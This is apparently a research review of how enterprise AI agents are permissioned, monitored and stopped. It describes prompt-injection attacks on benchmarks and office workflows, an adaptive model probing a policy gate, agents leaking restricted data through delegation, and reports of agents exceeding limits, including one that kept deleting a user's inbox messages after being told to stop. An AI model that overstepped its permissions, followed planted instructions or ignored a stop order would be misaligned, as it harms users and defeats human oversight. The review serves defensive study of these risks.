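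Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped further. In the best configuration, the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a good improvement for a few words of text, but in nearly half of the scenarios the agent still used a risky tool or didn't complete the task. A company that never wants the agent to use a powerful tool should remove that tool.

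### Per-call checks under attack

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a policy check that stands between the model and its tools, much like Amazon's AgentCore Policy. It tests each call in a fixed order:

1. **Scope.** Is the tool in the policy?
2. **Allowed values.** Is each restricted value, such as an account number, on the approved list?
3. **Money ceiling.** Is the amount a real number between zero and the limit?
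4. **Repeat protection.** Does an action that changes something carry a trusted key identifying that operation, so that the same payment can't go through twice?
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every test, and treats any error as a refusal.

ScopeGate blocked the payout change that LangChain had carried out. It also blocked all 48 attempts to get past it in a fixed test set, including altered spellings of names and malformed amounts. The set had already exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount. Simply checking whether an amount exceeds the limit can miss that value, so ScopeGate now requires a real number within the range.

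In an adaptive test, Mellafe Zuvic had a model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and gave it the reason for each refusal. The model attempted 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls made by two models, but ten calls are too few to show that false refusals are rare. Even if they were a random sample of a company's work, a system that wrongly refused 25% of legitimate calls would still allow all ten in about one test out of 18.

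The test policy was also simple, with one verified account. A real accounts department pays thousands of suppliers and regularly adds new ones, and someone has to verify each addition. Like Cedar, ScopeGate evaluates each call separately, so its ceiling doesn't limit the total across calls.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a more elaborate check on two public benchmarks. AgentCap requires certain values, such as the recipient of a payment, to appear in a trusted source. If a user asks an agent to pay her landlord, the landlord's account can come from her request but not from a stranger's message. AgentCap issues a short-lived token for each approved call. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

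On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only changed what the model wrote, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used values the policy should have restricted or sources it should have labeled.

AgentCap also blocked some legitimate work. Without any attack, it lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 points for GPT-4o. On the second benchmark, InjecAgent, the drops were 5.9 and 11.7 points, respectively. A competing system, Progent, had a model write the policies for each task and caused larger drops, because its rules often blocked values that the model hadn't anticipated.

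These results are the best evidence here that a per-call check can stop most attacks with tolerable drawbacks. But they come from single runs, and the benchmark attacks were not designed to get around AgentCap. Suresh and Gao also wrote each AgentDojo policy after reading the user task descriptions, whereas a company has to write its policy before it knows what employees will ask.

Some platforms instead have a language model judge each call, as Google does with semantic governance. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on the same operation with and without valid permission. Many operations were blocked because of failed reviews, not correct refusals. Adding a second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected some valid requests. A vendor's figure for blocked attacks is therefore hard to interpret without the matching figure for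 permitted actions.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

Delegation can remove a permission check even without an attack. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces in which one agent passes a person's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs across ten models, restricted information reached a requester who had no right to it. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did. When the specialist disclosed too much, the first agent nearly always passed the information on.

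The models did withhold some information. In the 30 runs about HR records, the requester never received pay data but did receive performance ratings in 21. A company that considers both confidential would still count those 21 runs as leaks.

In a retest that passed the requester's permissions along with the question, none of the 20 new runs disclosed restricted information, and all 20 still produced an answer. This supports applying the intersection rule at every handover. However, the retest used only one model setup, and disclosure rates in the original test ranged from 11% to 100% across models, so the improvement for any particular model is uncertain.

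In another of these workplaces, several agents offered compensation to the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and the company capped the total. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, even though each payment could be within the paying agent's limit. A rule that adds up payments only within one session, like Amazon's, would miss this if each agent used a separate session.

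*Delegation Without Trust* audits frameworks and also tests a broker that checks every call and narrows permissions at each handover. The researchers built the broker and also designed the agent system they compared it with, which passed one powerful credential to every agent and let the model decide what to allow. The broker blocked all four threats, and the other system blocked none.

In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions without the broker and an average of 1.5 with it. The 8,100 figure is just the size of the simulated environment, because the researchers gave the sub-agent access to everything. The 1.5 figure is more informative because it depends on the task and wouldn't grow with the size of the company. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens, though any sound signature scheme should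 reject random forgeries.

One attack on the broker succeeded. An attacker who could pose as the program that owned a stolen token could use the token. The researchers had stated this limit in advance, and it means the broker depends on the identity system beneath it. The tests used no live model. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

*DelegateGuard* includes live models and a wider choice of baselines. The tests cover five office workflows, such as scheduling meetings and summarizing contracts. Each workflow was tested with three ways of getting planted text to the agent and three kinds of misuse, for 45 attacks in total. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45. DelegateGuard blocked every proposal, as any correct implementation should have, because each action was outside the agent's grant.

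A longer test let agents converse and try again after a refusal. Without protection, 38 of 45 attacked workflows leaked data. With DelegateGuard, nine did, and agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. The table compares five treatments in a separate test that used scripted agents. It also covers a set of ten actions in which an agent either kept working after the user canceled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

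| Protection | Attacked workflows that leaked | Legitimate tasks completed | Unauthorized actions allowed, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 10 |
| List of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% | 10 |
| Rules for which data may go where | 20% | 100% | 10 |
| Filter that blocks messages containing the secret | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better at preventing leaks than a simple list of permitted destinations. It did better on the ten extra actions, because neither the list nor the data rules checked who still had valid permission. The filter stopped every leak but also blocked most legitimate work, because an agent that summarizes a confidential contract has to send confidential text to its user.

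All of DelegateGuard's leaks occurred in code review, where the agent legitimately posts comments that outsiders can read. The paper proves that such leaks are unavoidable for any check that ignores a message's content, because it can't block a comment containing a secret without also blocking harmless ones. A company therefore needs a content filter for public destinations even if its permissions are perfect.

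In the most practical result, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded after the researchers added one outside address to the agents' grants for convenience. DelegateGuard was working correctly, but this setup mistake meant it was enforcing a bad policy. It still stopped only the attacks that tried to act after the task had been canceled.

### What Microsoft lets an agent's account hold

Identity systems can limit such mistakes by blocking certain permissions for agents. Compass Security tested this in Microsoft's Entra Agent ID by trying to assign 1,041 permissions, covering 79 services, to an agent identity. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Six of the allowed permissions were among those Compass Security considers the most dangerous, and some had much the same effect as a blocked permission.

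An administrator still has to grant these permissions, so the count doesn't mean that agents normally hold them. Many of the 944 are probably harmless, and some agents need powerful ones. But administrators can't rely on Microsoft to refuse every dangerous permission.

Because an agent's credentials are kept on its blueprint, one compromised blueprint can affect every agent under it. If another company owns the blueprint, as may happen when a customer installs a vendor's agent, that company also holds the credentials. An agent's inherited permissions don't appear when an administrator looks up the agent itself, so a review has to include the blueprint.

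In about 460 further tests, Compass Security tried to alter blueprints and agents from accounts with different roles and permissions, and 60 attempts succeeded. Two common roles for administering ordinary applications gave no control over agents, which is a sensible separation. The work took roughly two weeks and did not consider Conditional Access. Microsoft was still changing the product, so the exact counts may already be out of date.

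### How far the results apply to commercial platforms

Zhao and Lin left a permission check out of each simulated company, and Zhang and colleagues left forbidden actions technically possible, because they needed to observe what the models would do. The failure rates therefore describe the model's behavior, not a whole platform's. In Workday's delegate mode, the permission check would refuse many of the same calls. It would not stop an agent from doing something the user could do but didn't ask for, so Zhang and colleagues' results probably apply more directly to that mode.

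The framework audits apply to companies that write their own agents. Neither audit covered Copilot Studio or Agentforce, so the results don't establish what those products do. Amazon's gateway supplies the per-call check that the frameworks lack, but only for calls that pass through it.

A few researchers have tried to get closer to the commercial products. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a simulated version of Salesforce's Agentforce with a similar interface and tools. Its designers built it on SuiteCRM, an open-source customer database, and expect results to transfer reliably to the real product. That seems reasonable for questions about the model, such as whether it follows an instruction hidden in a sales lead. It is much less convincing for questions about permissions, because SuiteCRM's access rules differ from Salesforce's.

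Tests of real products can reveal things that a simulation would miss. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude chatbot was set to require approval before creating a Gmail draft. The browser's log then recorded a request marked as needing no approval. This is one observation about one setting in a consumer product, and a draft does little harm, but it is a reason for companies to check that their approval settings work.

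Some results will also go out of date sooner than others. The cheaper models in Mellafe Zuvic's sweep and the small ones in the DelegateGuard tests are well behind current models, so their attempt rates are weak evidence of how an agent running on Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5 would behave. Results for fixed checks should hold for longer. ScopeGate, for example, returns the same decision whichever model proposes the call.

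Policy quality is harder to generalize from these tests to large companies. Researchers wrote the test policies for only a handful of tools and still made mistakes. Suresh and Gao's policy for a customer service agent covered just eight permissions, but two of its rules conflicted, so the agent could never delete a customer record. Their analysis software caught the conflict. A large company has far more tools and years of old permissions, and none of these tests measured how well its administrators would write the rules.

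## Incidents in live systems and surveys of companies

The tests above do not show what goes wrong in companies that use agents every day. Some evidence of this comes from publicly known incidents and from surveys in which companies describe their own practices.

Two of the incidents happened at Meta in 2026. Both involved Meta's own systems, not agents built on commercial platforms such as Copilot Studio and Agentforce, so they are not evidence about how those products perform. They are still useful because a customer of any platform could leave out the same checks.

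### Bad advice inside Meta

In March 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent's advice had led a Meta engineer to expose sensitive data to other employees. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which credits the original story to The Information, someone posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyze it. The agent posted a wrong answer without permission. When an employee acted on it, large amounts of data became visible to engineers who were not authorized to see it.

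Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and more than two according to ITPro. Knowles (2026) reported in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that Meta had confirmed the agent's role in the incident. Her account describes an ordinary query to an internal agent, so the details about the forum are less certain than the bad advice and the exposure.

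The agent apparently never opened the exposed data. An engineer exposed it using a human employee's permissions, so narrowing the agent's access to that data would not have helped. Holding the agent's answer in the forum until the colleague approved it could have helped, as could having the data systems block a change that opened sensitive records to so many people.

This incident was closer to a coworker giving bad advice, although no person had decided to give it. It was not a confused deputy in Gallo's sense, because the engineers who gained access had not requested it. ITPro reported that the incident prompted a security review.

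### Instagram accounts and the missing email check

The second incident harmed people outside Meta. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted support tool that people locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask to email them a password-reset link. The system should have rejected any email address that did not match the account, but it sent the link anyway, so strangers could take over accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a texted code.

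Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. In its letter, Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the password resets. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites a New York Times report that about 34,000 users were affected and that roughly 20,000 accounts were compromised, a figure consistent with Meta's filing.

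The compromised accounts included those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant, which the attackers defaced with pro-Iranian images, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attackers also claimed to have taken short usernames worth more than half a million dollars. They could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth in the compromised accounts, but Meta does not know which of these, if any, they read.

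The attackers used the support system's own authority, which covered many people's accounts. The system could not rely on delegated access, because a person who is locked out cannot sign in to grant it. It therefore had to establish who was asking before it did anything.

Meta maintains that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, while Krebs on Security describes hackers tricking a chatbot. Both accounts can be true, but Meta's is more useful for preventing a repeat. A better model could not have determined whether an unfamiliar address belonged to the account's owner, but ordinary software could have compared it with the address on file. Mellafe Zuvic's payment agent needs the same kind of check.

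The Meta case meets Gallo's four conditions for a confused deputy, but it most resembles BodySnatcher, the ServiceNow flaw that let outsiders impersonate administrators. Meta's system would have rejected the request if it had correctly identified the requester.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, canceled the outstanding links and made affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that two days later more users said they had lost their accounts, and people in the hackers' channels claimed the method still worked. This is weak evidence against Meta's version of events, since users may notice a theft late and people who sell stolen usernames have reason to boast. Meta kept its wider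 AI support program running, according to Android Authority's description of internal documents from the Times report.

A company could make the same mistake with a customer service agent on a commercial platform such as Salesforce's, where each company has to set up the identity check itself.

### Why incidents on commercial platforms are hard to count

Microsoft said it knew of no harm from EchoLeak, and ServiceNow said the same about BodySnatcher. These statements apply only to those flaws, not to cases such as an agent that shows staff each other's salaries because its builder connected it with a login that had too much access. In that case nothing in the product is broken, and the vendor may never hear about it.

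Breach notices are a poor way to find such cases. The Maine form lists Meta's breach only as "Other", and the only sign of AI involvement is the name of an attached file. Breach notification laws mainly cover personal information, so an agent that approves a bad payment or deletes the wrong record may not trigger a notice. Meta's Sev 1 incident became public through the press.

Surveys suggest that incidents are common. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes security practices, found that 65% of respondents had experienced at least one incident related to AI agents in the previous year. The alliance didn't name any platforms or describe individual cases, but some of the incidents probably involved commercial platforms. 40% mentioned business software with built-in automation when asked where companies had found agents they didn't know about.

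The alliance also reported that incidents exposed data for 61%, but did not make clear whether this means 61% of all respondents or only of those who had an incident. If it means the latter, about 40% of all respondents had an agent expose data.

### What the 70% and 49% figures measure

Illumio published the survey most relevant to permissions, which covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. The company sells software that limits which systems on a company's network can connect to each other. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October that, according to the survey, 70% of organizations let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes.

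The summary line of Zorz's article restates the first finding as 70% of organizations letting agents "act without human sign-off", which is broader than the result. The 70% could include a company that recently let an agent reset passwords by itself but still has a person approve every payment, and it might exclude a company that never required approval. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, describes the finding in terms of decisions, while Zorz mentions decisions and actions. Lagonsin's article does not give the exact question, so it is unclear how many decisions a company had to hand over to be included in the 70%.

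Fewer respondents were willing to remove people from specific tasks. Lagonsin reports that 32% were comfortable with AI running security investigations without human review and 29% with it deploying code changes unsupervised. The figure for granting or revoking access permissions was 26%, which is still high given that an agent that can change permissions can undo the limits on other agents, and possibly on itself.

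The 49% figure is based on a demanding standard. A company that logs every call through its gateway but misses one agent with a direct connection should answer no, even though it could investigate most incidents. So should a company that has not turned on the optional logs that many platforms leave off by default.

Most respondents (69%) agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only 25% named a defined set of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies intend to tighten an agent's limits once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." AWS similarly warns that an agent's permissions tend to grow.

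### How other surveys compare

The Cloud Security Alliance ran two surveys in January 2026. Token Security, which sells controls for AI agents, paid for the one on incidents, which had 418 responses. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the other, which had 228. The alliance published the results of the Aembit survey in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Palo Alto Networks ran another survey, on agents in software development. Pogorelec (2026) reported its findings in November in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*.

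| Survey's sponsor | Human approval | Tracing what agents did | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 70% let AI do things that needed approval a year earlier | 49% can audit every action | 25% name defined permitted actions as a main control |
| Token Security | 13% run agents fully autonomously; 53% review only higher-risk actions | 82% found agents they hadn't known about | 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope |
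| Aembit | — | 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's | 74% say agents often get more access than they need |
| Palo Alto Networks | 37% enforce manual security reviews | 40% have been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions | Nearly three-quarters let agents change code, its deployment settings or live systems |

The 70% and 13% figures can both be true because they measure different things. A company that lets agents handle low-risk tasks alone has given up some approvals without making its agents fully autonomous. The Token Security survey better reflects ordinary practice because respondents had to choose among several levels of autonomy. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. Many companies in the 70% could also have hesitated before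 going ahead.

The surveys agree more closely on identity. In the Aembit survey, 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. Palo Alto Networks found that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under the engineers' own identities or personal access tokens. Its survey covered development work, not HR or sales agents, but the problem is the same as when PayHelper used its builder's login. Sharing identities in this way probably helps explain why so many companies cannot reconstruct what an agent did.

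### How far to trust the answers

Companies tend to rate themselves higher on general survey questions than on specific ones. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but 49% could audit every action. In the Token Security survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had found unknown ones within a year. At least half of the respondents must therefore belong to both groups. Some of them may be right to be confident, because a company that searches thoroughly will find more agents. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) describes a similar gap in research by the identity security company Delinea. In that research, 99.7% of respondents had a formal policy on what data AI may access, but only about 51% said their companies check access against it in real time.

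The 49% is probably too high for the same reason. Respondents were judging their own companies' systems, and some may never have had to trace an agent's actions after an incident. Palo Alto Networks asked about past failures, which is more concrete, but a company that has never tried to reconstruct an agent's actions has no failure to report.

All four sponsors in the table sell security products and benefit if buyers think agents are out of control. Token Security and Aembit also helped write the questionnaires for the surveys they paid for, although the alliance's analysts interpreted the data. Sponsors choose what to ask, and few would ask how often an agent had worked all year without trouble. This doesn't make the numbers false, and Illumio published at least one result that does little to help its sales. Only 27% of its respondents said that advanced AI had made network segmentation,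 Illumio's main business, more important.

The samples are another weakness. If respondents were chosen at random, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points with 1,100 respondents, and between six and seven with 228. Those margins would not cover any bias in who chose to answer. Such figures can also be unstable. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of companies with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, compared with 56% in August. A drop of 19 points in a month more likely reflects a different mix of respondents than greater caution among companies.

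Incident counts can be too high or too low. Illumio's figure of 76% includes both security issues and "warning signs". The most common of these, at 35%, was an AI recommendation that would have created a risk if followed. An engineer at Meta did follow such a recommendation, but the 76% includes companies where someone caught the mistake. Only 24% of respondents said AI had accessed data it should not have reached. Mascellino (2026) reported another high figure in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, but an agent can exceed its intended scope without harming anyone.

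Companies also cannot report incidents they did not notice. In mid-May 2026, about a month after the takeovers began, a respondent at Meta could have truthfully said the company knew of no problem with its Instagram support tool.

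## Whether people can oversee these agents

Meta took 44 days to discover that strangers were taking over Instagram accounts through its support tool, then disabled the tool the same day. It could have done so at any time, but nobody knew there was a reason to. Overseeing an agent therefore takes more than an off switch. People in the company have to be able to do four things:

- trace each action to a person who granted the authority for it
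- limit what the agent may do before it starts
- stop the agent while it is working
- contest the result afterwards, and reverse it where possible

Surapani and colleagues say the purpose of an authorization system is to provide much the same abilities. They conclude that few documented deployments let people trace, limit and contest agents' actions reliably from end to end. They reviewed 89 sources, chiefly research papers and technical standards, so they would have missed a company that does all this well but has never published its design. Their conclusion is therefore better evidence about the literature than about what companies run.

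### Seven requirements and the gaps in them

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements but don't claim the list is exhaustive. They also used Amazon's documentation to rate Bedrock Agents, a separate service from AgentCore, on a scale of none, partial, substantial and complete.

| Requirement | What it demands | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Each call leads back through a verified chain to whoever authorized it | Substantial |
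| Explicit delegation | The grant states the permitted operations, recipients, time and purpose in a form software can check | Partial |
| Narrowing authority | No agent passes on more authority than it received | None |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn by combining sources | None |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, and someone can revoke it sooner | Substantial |
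| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model can refuse each call | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Records resist alteration and connect actions to people | Substantial |

The attributability rating for Bedrock Agents looks generous. Its calls don't lead back to a person, so it would fail the tracing test. AgentCore can do better because its on-behalf-of tokens identify the user.

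Aggregation is the widest gap, and the ten families of mechanisms in the review address it only partly or not at all. An assistant with permission to read a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts can work out a relationship that no single source discloses. Each lookup passes its permission check, and the company can find the problem only by studying the log afterwards.

Explicit delegation has better building blocks, but no standard lets a token describe the user's task. In the review's example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and an agent charges her card $847. Existing tokens can cap the amount, but the payment service can't use them to distinguish the flight from another $847 purchase.

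Tracing, revocation and auditing work best inside one company. They fail when another company's agent takes over part of a task, because neither company then has the full record or can revoke every permission.

### Who answers for an agent

Tracing an agent's action may lead to two people, a sponsor and an owner. Surapani and colleagues use "sponsor" to mean the person an agent acts for. The owner is responsible for the agent's setup and permissions. When Priya asked PayHelper for her payslip, she was the sponsor, and Martin, who built the agent, was probably its owner. An agent that runs on a schedule has no sponsor, so an investigator can ask only the owner.

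*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends linking every agent's ID to a named owner. The link can fail if several agents share an account, if an agent serves many people without recording who asked, or if the company's identity system never connected the agent to anyone. It also stops being useful when the owner leaves. If Martin resigns and nobody takes over PayHelper, the records still list him as its owner even though nobody is watching the agent.

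The commercial platforms can trace and limit what agents do reasonably well. Workday's delegate mode records both the agent and the user, and AgentCore's rules can test the values in a call. But a customer can undo either with one choice, such as connecting a tool with the builder's login or bypassing the gateway.

Strict registration can make oversight harder. Surapani and colleagues warn that staff who face a slow approval process will build agents outside it, using their own logins or shared keys, so the official route has to be easier than working around it.

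### What the person approving an action sees

Several platforms can require a person's approval before an agent acts. ServiceNow does this in its supervised mode, and Salesforce requires confirmation by default for actions taken by email. The amount of protection depends on what the approval prompt shows.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products it examined show a raw command on a single line. Some just ask whether to allow the action. Surapani and colleagues argue that such a prompt recreates the confused deputy in the person, who can't see what authority she is lending. They want the prompt to show:

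- the operation, its destination and the actual values
- the kinds of data involved
- the sources that influenced the request
- the authority the user originally granted

The reviewer should also be able to edit the values or narrow the permission, instead of only accepting or refusing.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this information helps. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

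Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The actual values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
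| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one unsafe request in four. Careful review is also slow. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take nearly two hours.

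An approval should cover only the values the reviewer saw. If the agent later changes the recipient, for example, it needs a new approval. The platform also has to verify who is approving, which ServiceNow's supervised mode failed to do in BodySnatcher.

### How approval becomes a habit

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

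Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a model to classify each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting that automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than employees would be because their own projects weren't at risk. But these two factors are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

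Software professionals describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they probably review requests less carefully than they reported.

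Habit can also lead people to turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

Letting people set rules in advance may protect them less than having them decide on each action individually. Yan (2026) compared the two approaches in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these excess actions, while those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting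 and reading private data blocked only about 40%.

The rules performed badly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when asked. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133. By contrast, the "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

Under Yan's strict measure, a call to the airport to confirm a flight was an excess action, though many participants may have welcomed it. Reading private messages is harder to excuse, yet 17 of the 23 people whose rules led to a prompt about it gave their approval. Participants reported high control in every version of the test, so asking employees whether they feel in control of an agent won't reveal whether they are.

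None of these studies tested Agentforce, ServiceNow or Copilot Studio. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that a company can test its own reviewers by adding harmless requests that they should refuse. It also recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed that limit.

### Stopping an agent that is already working

Yan recounts an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A typed order to stop is only more input to the model, so a reliable way to stop the agent has to work outside the model.

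Revoking an agent's permission may not stop it either. Suppose an agent that pays invoices gets a 60-minute token at 2:00, and its owner revokes its permission to pay at 2:05. If the payment service checks only whether the token has expired, the agent can keep paying until 3:00, which at one payment a minute is 55 more payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore requires that permission changes interrupt running work, instead of applying only when the next task starts.

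AgentCore's gateway is well designed for stopping an agent because it checks every call. An administrator could add a rule that forbids everything the agent does, and its next call through the gateway should fail. Microsoft's Conditional Access is less dependable because it may not stop an agent that already holds a token or is acting for a user. Workday gives outside agents four-hour tokens, so a customer needs to know whether revoking access takes effect before a token expires.

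Surapani and colleagues describe a test any company could run. A user authorizes an agent to query a database for an hour, then revokes the task after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail, even if the agent has saved its credentials. The test should also cover a query already in progress when the user revokes the task.

If an administrator stops a supervising agent that has handed out work, its sub-agents may keep running with nobody watching. Even in normal use, people have trouble seeing what sub-agents are doing. One professional told Salerno and colleagues that "honestly, you can't really perceive" it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a stop order pass from each agent to every agent it started. In case the order gets lost, each sub-agent should also have a time limit, and the platform should cap how many can run at once.

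When a company no longer needs an agent, it also has to remove what remains of it, including permissions such as the inactive grants that Google keeps. But deleting everything at once can destroy evidence. Surapani and colleagues suggest separate states for suspended and retired agents, so that a company can withdraw access immediately and still keep the records.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt high-risk AI systems. A consent screen at the start of a task doesn't give them that ability.

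### Contesting and reversing a result

Someone who objects to what an agent did needs to know who authorized the action, under which rule, and what text influenced it. The platforms' logs rarely identify that text, so an employee could show that an agent sent out her pay record but not that a stranger's email prompted it.

People can reverse some of an agent's actions but not others. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make a recipient forget an email. Meta canceled the password-reset links its tool had sent, but attackers might already have read private messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a period in which people can cancel an action, and saved checkpoints to which a long task can return. Holding outgoing payments for 30 minutes would give the owner of the invoice agent time to notice a mistake, and would be a minor delay for a customer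 waiting for a refund.

### Rules, approvals or fewer rights

People who work on agent security disagree about which control to rely on most. Some favor fixed rules at a gateway, because a rule applies the same way to the two-hundredth request as to the first and works when no one is on duty.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat models as possible insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even if it is not malicious. Companies already manage people with such access by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges and logging their activity. Nadella wants the controls on a model to sit outside it, and he wants an authorized person to "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task."

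Unlike an employee, who can lose her job, an agent can't be punished or held accountable, so technical limits have to replace deterrence. Microsoft's products also don't fully follow the advice. Copilot Studio still runs a tool call when the outside security service is slow to respond, which seems inconsistent with Nadella's instruction to assume that a model is compromised.

Some experimental evidence supports fixed controls. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which data. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The objection is that rules cover only what someone wrote into them, so a small refund to the wrong customer can still go through.

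Nadella is wary of filling that gap with more models, because one opaque model monitoring another produces "nested black boxes." But Anthropic's automated check is a model, and it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It seems reasonable to use such checks alongside fixed rules, as long as they can only refuse calls, not grant new permissions.

A second view is that people must approve consequential actions. Software can confirm that a supplier's account is on a list but not that the company still wants to pay the supplier. Surapani and colleagues would allow low-risk reads under narrow permissions but require fresh approval for external messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software deployments.

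The evidence on habit counts against frequent approvals more than against approval itself. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plans were surely rejected over quality, not safety, but the rejections suggest that people do think when the question is worth their time. However, a customer service agent's whole job is sending external messages, so if every message needs approval, its reviewers will soon be approving them without thinking too.

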